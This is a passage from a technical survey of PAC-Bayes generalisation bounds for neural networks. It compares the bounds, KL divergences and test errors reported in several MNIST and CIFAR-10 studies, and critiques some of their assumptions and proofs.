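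| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 |

The bound applies to the stochastic predictor, which makes about twice as many errors as the SGD network. On true labels, the bound is five to six times the stochastic predictor's test error. Dziugaite and Roy checked how far retraining had moved the centre of Q. The SGD weights lay closer to the new centre, relative to Q's variances, than any of 10,000 random draws did. The retrained Gaussian therefore still surrounds the SGD solution, but the bound does not cover that solution's own error.

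In the networks with two hidden layers, quadrupling the width multiplied the number of weights by seven. The KL divergence rose by only 48%, so it fell from 0.018 to 0.004 nats per weight, but the increase in the total still raised the bound from 0.170 to 0.223. The test error hardly changed. In the networks with one hidden layer, doubling the width had the same effect on a smaller scale. Choosing the width with the lowest bound would have meant using the narrowest network, with no gain in accuracy.

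The random-label run needed 120 passes to fit its labels, and its bound is correctly vacuous. The value 1.352 is the square-root term alone. The KL divergence is about ten times larger than it had to be, since the theorem requires only about 19,000 nats for a training error of 0.112 and a true error of 0.5. Leaving Q equal to the prior would have been better, giving a KL of zero and a bound just above 0.5. Dziugaite and Roy note that the optimisation should ideally have moved Q towards the prior. Because it did not, the bounds on true labels may also be higher than the best that a Gaussian Q could achieve.

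A bound based on the path norm, computed for comparison while SGD trained a 600-unit network on the same task, became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the training data, before the training error had fallen much below chance.

### Using the bound as the training objective

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues dropped the separate SGD stage. Their posterior Q starts equal to the prior, and SGD with momentum then adjusts its centre and variances to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound instead of the usual loss.

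They also used a sharper objective. For q < p, the relative entropy satisfies kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), which improves on 2(p − q)² whenever p is below 1/4. Solving for the error on new data gives

R(Q) ≤ (√(r(Q) + ε) + √ε)², where ε = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)

In the earlier example with zero training error and 5,000 nats, this quadratic form gives a bound of 0.167, between the square-root form's 0.204 and the relative-entropy form's 0.080. During training, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues replace r(Q) with cross-entropy. To keep it between 0 and 1, they set a minimum of 0.00001 on predicted probabilities and divide the loss by ln(100,000). The final bound again uses the error rate and the relative-entropy form.

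The table gives results on all ten MNIST classes for priors centred at random initial weights. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 600 units. "Reduced KL" is an objective from Bayesian deep learning that multiplies the KL term by 0.1 during training but not in the final bound.

| Network | Objective | KL (nats) | Stochastic test error | Test error at centre of Q | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
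| Fully connected | Square-root | 4,900 | 0.141 | 0.085 | 0.330 |
| Fully connected | Quadratic | 8,300 | 0.092 | 0.056 | 0.316 |
| Fully connected | Reduced KL | 41,100 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.552 |
| Convolutional | Square-root | 3,700 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.228 |
| Convolutional | Quadratic | 6,200 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.217 |
| Convolutional | Reduced KL | 23,700 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.365 |

For both networks, the objective with the lowest test error has the highest bound. Similarly, in the Langevin experiments of Harel and colleagues, the weakest noise gave the lowest test error and the highest bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues explain that the KL term tends to dominate the objective, so training mainly keeps Q near the prior. Ordinary training of the same networks gave test errors of 0.015 and 0.009. The bounds apply only to the stochastic predictor, but the network at the centre of Q is more accurate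 in every row.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

A prior centred at random weights contains no information about digits, so Q has to be far from it. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore trained a network in the ordinary way on half of the training images and centred the prior at the resulting weights. They reserved the other half for computing the bound, as Negrea and colleagues did with their subsets, but Q could be trained on all the images.

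The table shows their results with the quadratic objective. The last column gives the test error after ordinary training on nearly all the training images.

| Dataset and network | Share of data for prior | Test error at centre of prior | Stochastic test error | Published bound | Test error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
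| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 0.252 | 0.245 | 0.303 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.217 | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.181 | 0.141 |

For the fully connected network on MNIST, the learned prior reduced the KL divergence from 8,300 nats to about 60, and the bound from 0.316 to 0.028. An earlier method (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) learned a prior from all the training data and used differential privacy to account for reusing the data in the bound. With the same architecture, its lowest bound was 0.21, for a predictor with 12% test error.

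The published bounds for learned priors seem somewhat too low. They match the relative-entropy formula only if n is the size of the whole training set, but n should count only the images that the prior was not trained on. With n = 30,000, the same training errors and KL divergences give bounds of about 0.032 for the fully connected network on MNIST and 0.017 for the convolutional one. In the last row of the table, where only 15,000 images remain, the bound rises from 0.181 to about 0.21.

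The simplest alternative to these bounds is one computed from a test set. With 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality limits a network's true error to its test error plus 0.012, with 95% confidence. For the ordinarily trained networks, this gives 0.027 and 0.021 on MNIST and 0.154 for the 15-layer network on CIFAR-10. The PAC-Bayes bound is lower than the Hoeffding bound only for the convolutional MNIST network, for which the relative-entropy form of the test-set bound gives 0.012. The test-set bound also applies to the trained network without added noise.

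The reserved half of the training set can serve as a test set for the network at the centre of the prior. With 30,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.007 to the error measured on them. If the fully connected network's error on those images equals its test error, this gives an upper bound of 0.027 on its true error, without any KL term. Training Q afterwards barely changed the test error on MNIST. The MNIST bound is therefore mostly a validation result for the prior's network, an objection Luo and colleagues raised against their own bounds.

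On CIFAR-10, the posterior can learn more from the second half of the data, but the bound then loosens. With a third objective, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues lowered the nine-layer network's test error from 0.252 at the centre of the prior to 0.231, while the published bound rose to 0.373. They hope such methods will make it possible to use all the data for both training and certification. In these experiments, the stochastic predictors with learned priors and the quadratic objective were still less accurate than ordinary networks.

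### Measuring the KL divergence as an area

Maurer and colleagues found a way to estimate the KL divergence of a Gibbs distribution without retraining a Gaussian or splitting the data. As before, L is the training loss and the partition function Z(β) is the average of exp(−βL) over the prior. Let ℓ(β) be the average training loss of networks drawn from the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature β. Differentiating −ln Z(β) with respect to β gives exactly ℓ(β). Since Z(0) = 1, it follows that

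−ln Z(β) = integral from 0 to β of ℓ(γ) dγ

The KL divergence is the average of ln(exp(−βL)/Z(β)), which is −βℓ(β) − ln Z(β). Therefore

KL = integral from 0 to β of [ℓ(γ) − ℓ(β)] dγ

The KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the prior is the area between the curve of average training loss against β and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the loss. Langevin training at several values of β estimates the average losses, so there is no need to compute Z(β). Multiplying each interval's width by the loss at its left end, where the curve is highest, overestimates the area if anything.

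An invented example with n = 8,000 shows why this can separate true labels from random ones. For simplicity, it uses the error rate as the loss.

| β | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, true labels | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average loss, random labels | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

For true labels the rectangles add up to 2,360, and subtracting 64,000 × 0.01 leaves 1,720 nats. For random labels the result is 12,340 nats. The relative-entropy bound is 0.23 for true labels and 0.87 for random labels. The argument of Harel and colleagues, which uses only β and the initial loss, would give a limit of 32,000 nats in both cases. The difference comes from how fast the loss falls while β is still small. In the experiments of Maurer and colleagues on MNIST with true labels, the training error had already fallen from 0.5 to 0.17 at β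 = 500.

Langevin training that starts from the prior may not have reached the Gibbs distribution. Maurer and colleagues show that its KL divergence from the prior is at most

s·βℓ(0) + (1 − s)·(integral from 0 to β of ℓ(γ) dγ)

Here s is the fraction of the initial KL divergence from the Gibbs distribution that remains. At the start s is 1, which gives the limit of Harel and colleagues. If the run converges, s falls to zero, leaving only the area under the curve.

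### Running averages and calibration on random labels

Most of the experiments used two-class versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 2,000 to 8,000 training images. In the main ones, Maurer and colleagues ran Langevin training at β = 0, 500 and 1,000, and then at doubled values up to 64,000. To estimate the average loss at each β, they kept a running average over the iterates:

new average = 0.01 × current loss + 0.99 × old average

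The most recent hundred or so iterates dominate this average. The run lasted at least 4,000 steps and stopped once a slower average, which used 0.0025 in place of 0.01, no longer fell. Maurer and colleagues know of no sufficient test for convergence. Versions of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains can't provide an error margin here because nobody knows how quickly these chains mix.

A rigorous bound would also have to include the distance between the Langevin distribution and the Gibbs distribution. Maurer and colleagues calculate that, even with optimistic constants, this would require a learning rate of about 10⁻⁷, whereas they used 0.005 or 0.01. They therefore calibrate the area by repeating every run with random labels, for which the true error is known to be 1/2. They multiply the random-label area by a factor r, use the result as the KL divergence, and choose the smallest r for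 which the bound is at least 1/2 at every β. The reported bound uses the true-label area multiplied by the same r.

The calibration is a heuristic, so the reported number is not a proved guarantee. The calibration assumes that the KL divergences for true and random labels have the same ratio as the two areas, and the supporting argument is a sketch for linear regression at large β. It also needs an upper limit on the KL divergence for random labels, but a true error of 1/2 implies only a lower limit under the theorem. At the β where the calibrated bound equals 1/2, r times the area equals this lower limit, and the actual divergence may be larger. Maurer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the theorem is tight.

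In all reported cases r is below 1, so calibration lowers the bounds. For networks with two hidden layers, r was 0.77 on MNIST and 0.89 on CIFAR-10, and it varied little over ten random seeds. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, it was 0.08 on MNIST, which cuts the estimated KL divergence to less than a tenth.

Calibration also means that random labels can no longer test the bound, as they did for Dziugaite and Roy's, because r is chosen to keep the bound on random labels at or above 1/2. The close fit that a single factor gives over the whole range of β is still informative. The independent evidence comes from test errors on true labels, which stayed below the bound in every case that Maurer and colleagues tried.

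They also trained the same networks with ordinary SGD. The table compares the results for 8,000 training images. The CIFAR-10 task is to tell animals from vehicles, and VGG-16 is a standard deep convolutional network.

| Dataset and network | SGD test error | Langevin test error, β = 64,000 | Calibrated Langevin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,000 units | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| MNIST, 3 × 500 units | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.131 |
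| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 1,500 units | 0.142 | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 1,000 units | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.281 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.203 |

The SGD test errors are below the bounds in all six rows, but the bounds are for Langevin training. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the bounds may also hold for SGD because it is the limit of Langevin training as β goes to infinity, and they call for more validation. But even in their linear-regression sketch, the KL divergence keeps growing with the logarithm of β, so a bound at β = 64,000 does not become a bound for SGD in the limit.

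On the full ten-class MNIST task, the fully connected network had a test error of 0.034 and a calibrated bound of 0.247. The best earlier bound in Maurer and colleagues' comparison is 0.316, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained with the quadratic objective for a predictor with a test error of 0.092. For the convolutional network, the calibrated bound is 0.203 and the best earlier bound is 0.217. The comparison covers only priors chosen without data, and it compares a calibrated estimate with a proved bound. Maurer and colleagues also describe the calibration only for two classes, where the error on random labels is 1/2 rather than the 0.9 for ten balanced classes.

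### Removing the cost of weight rescalings

All these KL divergences compare distributions over weights, so they also count differences that have no effect on predictions, such as the order of the units in a hidden layer. A layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent orderings. Dziugaite and Roy show that, for a prior that treats the orderings alike, spreading Q over all of them would reduce the KL divergence by at most ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats. They found no practical way to calculate the actual reduction. SGD probably does not reorder the units, so centring the prior at the initial weights avoids part of this excess. It gave much better bounds than centring the prior at zero.

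*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) deals with a different symmetry. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number κ and dividing its outgoing weights by κ leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling can, however, change the KL divergence a great deal. If a unit has one incoming weight of 4 and one outgoing weight of 1, and the prior is centred at zero with variance 1, the distance term is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5 nats. With κ = 1/2, both weights become 2 and the term falls to 4.

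Since the theorem holds for every Q, the analyst may replace Q by any rescaled version that makes the same predictions, even after seeing the data. For a prior with variance σ², the part of the KL divergence that depends on κ for a single unit is

(cκ² + a/κ²)/(2σ²) − (number of incoming weights − number of outgoing weights)·ln κ

Here c and a are the sums of the average squared incoming and outgoing weights under Q. The best κ comes from a quadratic equation and depends on the scaling of neighbouring units, so the algorithm of Rouchouse and colleagues goes through the units repeatedly. They prove that it converges to the single best combination of scalings, because the KL divergence is strictly convex in the logarithms of the κ's.

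In principle, one could remove the effect of rescaling by comparing distributions over quantities that rescaling does not change, such as the products of weights along the network's paths. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the bound remains valid and that the resulting KL divergence is never larger than the one from the best fixed scalings. They found this divergence impractical to compute because products of Gaussian weights are not Gaussian and different paths share weights.

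The tests of fixed scalings used fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million, all trained with ordinary SGD. Q is a Gaussian centred at the trained weights, with the same standard deviation for every weight, so the bound applies to the SGD network with noise added to its weights, without retraining. Rescaling typically cut the KL divergence to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half. Some bounds fell from above 1 to below 1, but with ten classes a bound must be below 0.9 to beat random guessing.

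Part of the gain on MNIST probably comes from the choice of prior. The prior's standard deviation was 1 and Q's was 0.03, which adds 3.0 nats per weight to the KL divergence before any distance term, or about 2,390 nats for a hidden unit with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by ten brings their spread closer to the prior's and reduces the total to about 640 nats. A prior with standard deviation 0.1 would have reduced it to about 595 without any rescaling. On CIFAR-10, Rouchouse and colleagues did vary the prior's standard deviation, between 0.01 and 1. However, their convergence proof requires a prior centred at zero, and they do not test how much rescaling would reduce the KL divergence with a prior centred at the initial weights.

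## Experiments that vary network width

Widening a network's hidden layers adds many weights but often barely changes its test error. The effect on a PAC-Bayes bound depends on whether the KL divergence per weight falls fast enough to offset the added weights.

### What extra weights add to the KL divergence

In an MNIST network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of W units and ten outputs, raising W from 600 to 1,200 increases the number of weights d from about 0.84 million to 2.40 million. If the posterior Q has half the prior's variance for every weight, the variance part of the Gaussian formula is ½(0.5 − 1 + ln 2), or 0.0966 nats per weight. This comes to 80,900 nats at W = 600 and 231,300 nats at W = 1,200. Even if training does not move the centre of Q, the bound on the gap at n = 60,000 rises from 0.82 to 1.39.

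A larger posterior variance can offset the increase. If Q's variance is a fraction 1 − ε of the prior's and ε is small, each weight adds only about ε²/4 nats. The wider network would stay at 80,900 nats if its posterior variance were 68% of the prior's instead of 50%. An informative bound needs the two variances to be much closer. To keep the variance part at 5,000 nats, the posterior variance has to be 85% of the prior's at W = 600 and 91% at W = 1,200. Q can also use different variances for different weights. If some of the added weights barely affect the output, Q can leave them at the prior's variance, where they add nothing. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, which used a separate variance for each weight, the KL divergence rose by only 31% between two networks of about these sizes.

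Weights that move less reduce the distance term, but in this example the variance part rises by 150,400 nats. A shorter distance can cancel that increase only if the narrower network's distance term was at least that large, in which case its bound was already 1.39 or more. Distance matters most when Q is as wide as the prior. A total move of 100 prior standard deviations then adds 5,000 nats at both widths, although the typical weight moves by 0.11 standard deviations in the narrower network and 0.065 in the wider one.

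### Treating a trained network as a majority vote

Biggs and Guedj (2022), in *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, bound the error of one-hidden-layer networks trained by ordinary SGD. Unlike most PAC-Bayes bounds, theirs apply to the trained network itself, without noise in its weights.

Their method relies on the choice of activation function. Suppose a hidden unit outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x, where the input x has length 1 and w is Gaussian with mean u and variance 1 per weight. Its average output is erf(u·x/√2), where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. A network with erf units therefore computes the average output of a randomised network with sign units. For two classes, this makes the trained network a majority vote over predictors drawn from a suitable Q. When the majority is wrong, at least half of the draws are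 wrong, so the network's error is at most twice the average error of Q, which the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds. With more classes, or with GELU units (a smooth relative of ReLU), the network is only approximately a majority vote, and the bound needs a small extra assumption.

The table shows results that Biggs and Guedj report for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset and units | Bound | Bound with data-dependent prior | Test error |
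|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class MNIST, erf | 0.837 | 0.286 | 0.038 |
| Two-class Fashion-MNIST, erf | 0.426 | 0.297 | 0.085 |
| MNIST, erf | 0.772 | 0.490 | 0.046 |
| MNIST, GELU | 0.693 | 0.293 | 0.043 |
| Fashion-MNIST, erf | 0.984 | 0.727 | 0.150 |
| Fashion-MNIST, GELU | 0.976 | 0.568 | 0.153 |

Biggs and Guedj call their bounds non-vacuous because they are below 1, but only three of the six bounds with data-free priors are below the error rate of random guessing, compared with all six with data-dependent priors. The data-free bounds are also in the wrong order for the two-class tasks, since Fashion-MNIST has about half the bound of MNIST but more than twice the test error.

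The code for these experiments, *shallow-nets*, takes a learning rate and a width as its settings. A margin bound from the same paper shows how width can enter such a bound directly. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and the bound counts a training example as an error if its margin is at most γ. Lemire Paquin and colleagues write out the constants. Apart from small logarithmic terms, the complexity term is

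(17 ln n / n) × (2v_max·W/γ)² × [‖U − U₀‖²/(2W) + (ln 2)‖V‖²/(v_max²·W)]

Here U and V are the matrices of hidden and output weights, U₀ is the initial value of U, and v_max is the size of the largest output weight. The first part of the bracket is an average over hidden units, so it need not grow with W. The squared factor in front has the form that Hoeffding's inequality gives for how many hidden units one must sample at random to reproduce the network's outputs to within the margin.

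If the output weights shrink as 1/√W and the other quantities stay fixed, the contribution from the hidden weights stays constant, but the contribution from the output weights grows in proportion to W. With ten classes, W = 100, output weights of size 0.1, γ = 1 and n = 60,000, the output weights alone contribute 8.6, which makes the error bound practically 1.

### How fast two bounds grow

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared this margin bound with their own smoothness-based bound for the network at the centre of Q. They trained erf networks on MNIST for 100 passes with Adam, varied the width and the batch size at two learning rates, and averaged over three random seeds. They then fitted a power law to each quantity. An exponent of 0.274, for example, means that doubling the width multiplies the quantity by 2^0.274, or 1.21.

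| Quantity | Width exponent, η = 0.01 | Width exponent, η = 0.05 | Batch-size exponent, η = 0.01 | Batch-size exponent, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin bound | 0.759 | 0.457 | −0.136 | −0.237 |
| Smoothness-based bound | 0.274 | 0.378 | 0.078 | −0.152 |
| Test error | −0.045 | −0.107 | −0.026 | −0.024 |

At the lower learning rate, doubling the width raises the margin bound by 69% and the smoothness-based bound by 21%, while the test error falls by 3%. At the higher learning rate, the bounds rise by 37% and 30% and the test error falls by 7%. Both bounds therefore loosen as width grows, even though the wider networks are slightly more accurate. The smoothness-based bound grows more slowly at both learning rates, but the gap between the two increases shrinks from 48 percentage points at the lower rate to 7 at the higher rate.

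Batch size hardly affects the test error, yet at η = 0.01 the two bounds move in opposite directions on the same networks as batch size increases. Lemire Paquin and colleagues suggest that their bound responds more strongly to its flatness measures, which can increase with batch size. At η = 0.05 both bounds fall. Most of the fall in the smoothness-based bound happens between batch sizes of 200 and 500. From 500 to 2,000 its exponent is only 0.009, so a single power law fits this bound poorly.

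These exponents are for an artificial sample size, because both bounds equal 1 after optimisation at the true n, so there would be nothing to compare. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained the networks on the real data and changed only n in the formulas, to 10¹¹ for the width experiments (about 1.7 million times the size of the MNIST training set) and 6 × 10⁹ for the batch-size experiments.

The exponents probably depend on this choice, because as n grows, the complexity terms shrink relative to the training loss and the best values of the margin and the posterior variance change. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also replaced some worst-case quantities with the largest values they observed during training, which makes the bounds optimistic. They present the results only as a comparison of relative behaviour. They used Adam, so the exponents for SGD could also differ.

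To find out where the growth comes from, Lemire Paquin and colleagues fixed the posterior variance and the scale of the loss across widths at η = 0.01. The whole bound then grew with an exponent of 0.293. One of its terms, the length of the weight vector multiplied by a flatness measure built from first and second derivatives of the network's outputs, grew with an exponent of 0.232. The flatness measure contributed 0.110 of this and the length of the weight vector 0.122. The rest of the bound grew faster, with an exponent of 0.378. One likely reason is that the theory also uses a worst-case limit on how much noise in the weights changes the loss, and for fixed weight norms this limit grows roughly in proportion to W. They conclude that bounds for the network at the centre of Q should keep as many measured quantities as possible.

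### A bound that falls with width on MNIST

Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, find the opposite trend on MNIST. Their method, T2pm-SGD, is a variant of the approach of Neu and colleagues, which adds noise only in the proof. The noise accumulates over the run in the original approach, but T2pm-SGD adds a single fresh draw to each real iterate, so the noisy weights stay close to the real ones.

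Their bound on the average gap also has a trajectory term and a flatness term. In one version, the trajectory term is built from a sum in which each step contributes

d·ln(1 + η²v/(dτ²))

Here v is the total variance of the gradient and τ² is the variance of the noise for each weight. When the number of weights d is large, a step contributes almost exactly η²v/τ², which does not depend on d. For example, with η = 0.01, τ = 0.005 and v = 1, a step contributes 4.0 whether the network has 50,000 weights or 5 million. The flatness term is roughly proportional to τ² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. This sum grows with d only if the added directions are curved.

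Xiong and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The bound fell as the width of the fully connected network rose from 64 to 512, but it became slightly looser as the number of filters in AlexNet's first layer rose from 32 to 96. The measured gap stayed fairly small and stable in both cases.

The results on MNIST differ from those of Lemire Paquin and colleagues mainly because the bounds depend on different quantities. The smoothness-based bound contains weight norms and worst-case limits that grow with W. The bound of Xiong and colleagues depends on the gradients during the run and the curvature near the iterates, both of which can shrink in a wider network. Wider networks may, for instance, fit the digits in fewer steps and have small gradients afterwards, although Xiong and colleagues do not test this explanation.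 The two groups also used different optimisers, and only Lemire Paquin and colleagues used an artificial n.

The downward trend is weak evidence that wider networks have better guarantees. Xiong and colleagues set a constant describing the spread of the loss to 1 for simplicity, so the plotted values are not certified limits on the generalisation gap.

The proof for bounded losses also seems to contain an error. It compares two runs whose training sets differ in one example, and bounds each step's contribution to the KL divergence between their noisy weights by η²c²/(n²τ²), where c limits how far a single example's gradient can lie from the average. Suppose the gradients of the two runs differ by the same vector of length c/n at every step. After k steps the runs are kηc/n apart, and with one fresh draw of noise the divergence is k²η²c²/(2n²τ²). This is k/2 times the proof's bound on the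 total, or 500 times after 1,000 steps. With accumulated noise, the variance would be kτ² and the divergence would stay within the bound. Replacing accumulated noise with a fresh draw therefore keeps the flatness term small, but also removes the justification for adding up the steps in this way.

### Why the KL divergence can stay constant

The KL divergence need not grow with width if the prior and the network's scaling suit each other. *Wide stochastic networks* (Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet, 2021) studies a stochastic predictor with one hidden layer of W units. Each weight has a trainable mean and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the network divides the weight by the square root of the number of inputs to its layer. The means start as independent standard Gaussian draws, and the prior is the distribution of the weights at initialisation.

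With this scaling, the noise in the output has about the same variance at every width, because it is a sum of W contributions that are each divided by √W. Moving the means by a total distance J can change the average output by order J, also at every width. If the noise keeps its initial variance, the KL divergence is J²/2. The same KL divergence therefore has about the same effect on the predictions, relative to the noise, at any width.

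Clerico and colleagues prove that the output for a fixed input becomes Gaussian as the width W grows, with an error of order 1/√W. This holds throughout training as long as the means and standard deviations stay within a fixed total distance of their starting values. They also show that the square of this distance is at most twice the KL divergence, so a very wide network's output stays nearly Gaussian if training keeps the KL divergence below a fixed limit.

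The Gaussian formula gives the average error rate directly, so training can minimise the relative-entropy bound without using cross-entropy as a substitute. On two-class MNIST with W = 1,200, this method gave a bound of 0.177 and a test error of 0.069. Minimising the square-root bound with cross-entropy gave a higher bound, 0.198, but a lower test error, 0.046. On all ten classes, the Gaussian method gave a lower bound and a lower test error (0.281 and 0.108) than the best of the standard objectives (0.374 and 0.264). The final bounds use sampled networks, so they do not depend on the Gaussian approximation.

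For the two-class bound of 0.177, the reported complexity term corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2,940 nats, so the means moved a total distance of about 77. This is only 8% of the length of their starting vector, which is about 970. All the MNIST experiments used the same width, so they do not test whether the bound stays constant as width changes.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, did vary the width, from 64 to 262,144 units on MNIST and to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. Their bound is not a PAC-Bayes bound. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can match random signs, but it also depends on the distance from the initial weights. The main measure of this distance is

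sum over hidden units j of |vⱼ|·‖uⱼ − uⱼ⁰‖

Here vⱼ is the output weight of unit j, and uⱼ and uⱼ⁰ are its final and initial incoming weights. If every output weight is 1/√W and a total distance D is spread evenly over the units, each unit moves by D/√W and the sum is D at any width. Otherwise, the bound depends on the number of units only through logarithms. By contrast, an earlier PAC-Bayes bound that Lei and Xie discuss multiplies the distance by √W, a factor of 512 for their widest network.

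Lei and Xie trained networks to tell the digit 1 from 7 and aeroplanes from cars, using SGD with momentum 0.9, batch size 256 and an initial learning rate of 0.001. The sum above was much smaller than the same sum measured from zero, and their bound stayed below 1 for networks with far more weights than examples. They stopped each run once the training error fell below 0.1 or the run reached a maximum number of passes, so some of the short distances may reflect limited training.

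Cao and Gu's width-independent guarantee also relies on the weights moving little, whereas Harel and colleagues' bound avoids depending on width because the initial loss barely changes with width.

### Large networks that contain small ones

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, ask how well a network would generalise if the optimiser were not biased towards simple solutions. They analyse a ReLU network drawn uniformly at random from all those of width W and depth D that fit every training label to within a small tolerance and whose weights lie between −M and M. Nobody could carry out this sampling for a real network, but analysing it separates the effect of the architecture from that of SGD.

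In PAC-Bayes terms, the prior P is uniform over the allowed weights, and the posterior Q is the same distribution restricted to networks that fit the data. The KL divergence is then ln(1/f), where f is the fraction of the prior's volume that fits the data. If one network in a million fits, the KL divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

A small network that represents the true labelling rule guarantees that f is not too small. Suppose that it has width w and depth d. One can place it inside the large network by using w units in each layer to carry out its calculations. The weights that lead from the other units into these w units must be close to zero, but the weights leading into the other units are free. This restricts about wW weights per layer instead of W². Up to logarithmic factors, Madhow and Wang prove an error limit of order

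w·d·W·D/n

The small network appears only in the proof, so the best available one determines the limit even if nobody knows which network that is. Doubling the width W only doubles this limit, although it quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers.

The theorem does not give informative numbers for MNIST-sized problems. Take n = 60,000, w = 10, d = D = 2, M = 1, a tolerance of 1, and 784 inputs between −1 and 1. Even with the leading constant set to 1, the formula gives an error limit of about 10 at W = 600 and 20 at W = 1,200. The actual constant grows with the number of inputs and outputs.

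Madhow and Wang extend the result to data in which m of the n labels are wrong. The bound is then of order W(wD + m)d/n, again up to logarithmic factors. The proof adds units to the small network to fit the wrong labels, which shows that enough large networks fit all the labels. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound does not shrink to zero as n grows, and it increases with W. If every label is random, m equals n and the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

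### A bound that ignores the network's weights

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) presents a bound that does not depend on width, depth or the number of weights. Its prior is a Dirichlet process, which is a distribution over possible data distributions rather than over weights. Updating the prior with the training examples gives the posterior. Training a network on a data distribution drawn from either one produces a set of weights, so the prior and posterior each imply a distribution over weights.

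Vashishtha divides the space of images into K cells and counts the training images in each. A Dirichlet prior describes how much probability each cell might contain before the counts are known, and a Dirichlet posterior describes the same after the counts are added. The bound uses the KL divergence between these two distributions. This divergence therefore compares beliefs about how common different kinds of images are, rather than distributions over weights.

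Vashishtha tested six networks on MNIST with K = 256, from a linear classifier with 7,850 weights to a convolutional network with 4.2 million. The reported error bounds range from 16.1% for the linear classifier to 8.8% for the largest network, whose test error was 0.8%. For all six networks, the bound equals the training error plus 8.70 percentage points, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 900 nats, so the bound ranks the networks in the same order as training error.

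The proof does not justify using this KL divergence. Processing the data distributions through a training algorithm cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between the two weight distributions is at most that between the full Dirichlet processes. But grouping the data into cells also cannot increase the divergence, so 900 nats is a lower limit on the full value, and the divergence between the weight distributions could be far larger than that. With a continuous base distribution, the full value is infinite, because a data distribution drawn from the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training images, while one drawn from the prior gives them zero probability.

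The theorem allows any partition, including a single cell that contains all the data, and this case shows the error. The prior and posterior then both give that cell probability 1, so the KL divergence is zero. At n = 60,000, the theorem would limit the generalisation gap of every network to 0.9 percentage points.

The bound also fails the random-label control. Shuffling the labels does not change the number of images in each cell, so the KL divergence would still be about 900 nats. For a network that memorised the shuffled MNIST labels, the bound would limit the error to about 9%, although the error on new data would be 90%. A valid PAC-Bayes bound would need a KL divergence of about 138,000 nats. This bound therefore does not apply to weights fitted to the same data, whether they come from SGD or from the Dirichlet posterior, whose draws place about 99.98% of their probability on the training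 examples.

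## Experiments that vary learning rate, batch size and momentum

Learning rate, batch size and momentum don't change the number of weights, so they can affect a PAC-Bayes bound only by changing where SGD takes the weights and how widely it scatters them. In the quadratic model of SGD near a minimum, a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) adds noise that widens the posterior, which should lower the bound.

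### A bound that falls as η/B rises

He, Liu and Tao (2019), in *Control Batch Size and Learning Rate to Generalize Well*, put the quadratic model's Gaussian into a PAC-Bayes bound. As before, H is the Hessian at the minimum, V is the covariance of single-example gradients, and Σ solves HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)V. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √{[(η/B)·tr(VH⁻¹) − 2 ln det Σ − 2d + 4 ln(1/δ) + 4 ln n + 8] / (8n − 4)}

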